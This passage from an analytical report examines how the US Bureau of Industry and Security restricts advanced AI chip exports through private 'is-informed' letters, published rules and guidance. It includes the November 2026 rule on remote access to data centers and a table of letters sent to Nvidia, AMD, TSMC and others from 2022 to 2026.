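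The November rule addressed a gap that had existed since the 2022 letters, which did not stop companies from renting restricted chips in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

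BIS put the rule on public display on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, giving buyers three days' warning. A private letter could hardly have saved much more time. Letters would also have worked poorly here because many data center operators around the world could rent computing power to Chinese customers. BIS gave operators that already did so 90 days to get a license, allowed 30 days for some goods in transit, and invited comments until 19 January 2027.

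Between the two rules, BIS also used published guidance. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that companies need a license to sell advanced AI chips to any business whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the business itself is elsewhere, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that lawyers described this as a clarification of existing controls rather than a new one. Such guidance reaches everyone at once, like a rule, but it can only explain existing requirements.

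### Are letters replacing rules?

BIS has been publishing less. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in a letter of 29 July 2026 that BIS had issued only four Federal Register updates that year, the fewest in 24 years (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023.

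Letters take much less work than rules, so an agency short of staff has an obvious reason to prefer them. Warren was criticizing the administration and relied partly on press reports, but the licensing figures can be checked against BIS's own annual reports. Her letter does not mention is-informed letters, though, and the dates only partly fit a staffing explanation. BIS was still adding companies to the Entity List in October 2025, months after it wrote to Nvidia, AMD and the software companies. Evidently it could publish restrictions that year but chose not to publish the ones in its letters.

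The trade talks with China are a better explanation for the 2025 letters. BIS reversed both sets, wholly or in practice, within four months, as the two governments eased their restrictions on each other. Letters suit such bargaining because officials can drop them without explaining why in public. Officials can trade away published rules too. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies' affiliates, but it had to do so openly, in the Federal Register.

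Staff shortages at BIS also make the letters more restrictive than they look by slowing decisions on the resulting license applications. When decisions take two months on average and some take much longer, a company may lose its customer even if officials have no objection to the sale.

The November 2026 rule is strong evidence that letters have not entirely replaced rules. It is long, technically complicated and binding on companies worldwide, and BIS completed it despite the problems Warren described. The narrower change since January 2025 is that when BIS restricts a particular product or factory by letter, companies can no longer assume that a rule for their competitors will soon follow.

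| Date | Recipients | Goods | Legal ground | How it became public | Disclosed or reported cost | Did a rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia, AMD | A100, H100, MI250 and similar chips | Military use or user | Nvidia's 8-K, five days later | $400 million of Nvidia's sales at risk in one quarter | Yes, after 42 days |
| July 2023 | Nvidia and reportedly AMD | Some A100 and H100 products for the Middle East and other regions | Not disclosed | Nvidia's quarterly report in August | No immediate material effect | Yes, after 11 to 15 weeks |
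| 23 October 2023 | Nvidia | A100, A800, H100, H800, L40S | Not disclosed | Nvidia's filing the next day | No meaningful near-term effect expected | BIS had released it six days earlier |
| November 2024 | TSMC | AI chips of 7 nm or below for Chinese customers | Not disclosed | Reuters | Not disclosed | Yes, after 65 days |
| April 2025 | Nvidia, AMD | H20, MI308 and equivalents | Supercomputer use | Company filings about a week later | Nvidia: $4.5 billion charge, $2.5 billion unshipped; AMD: charge of about $800 million | No; licenses from August 2025 |
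| May 2025 | Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys | Chip design software | Military use or user | Company statements and filings | Synopsys suspended its forecasts | No; BIS withdrew the letters in July |
| April 2026 | Several toolmakers, reportedly including Lam, Applied Materials and KLA | Tools and materials for two Hua Hong plants | Not disclosed | Reuters, about a week later | Possibly billions of dollars in sales, according to one source | None known by early December 2026 |
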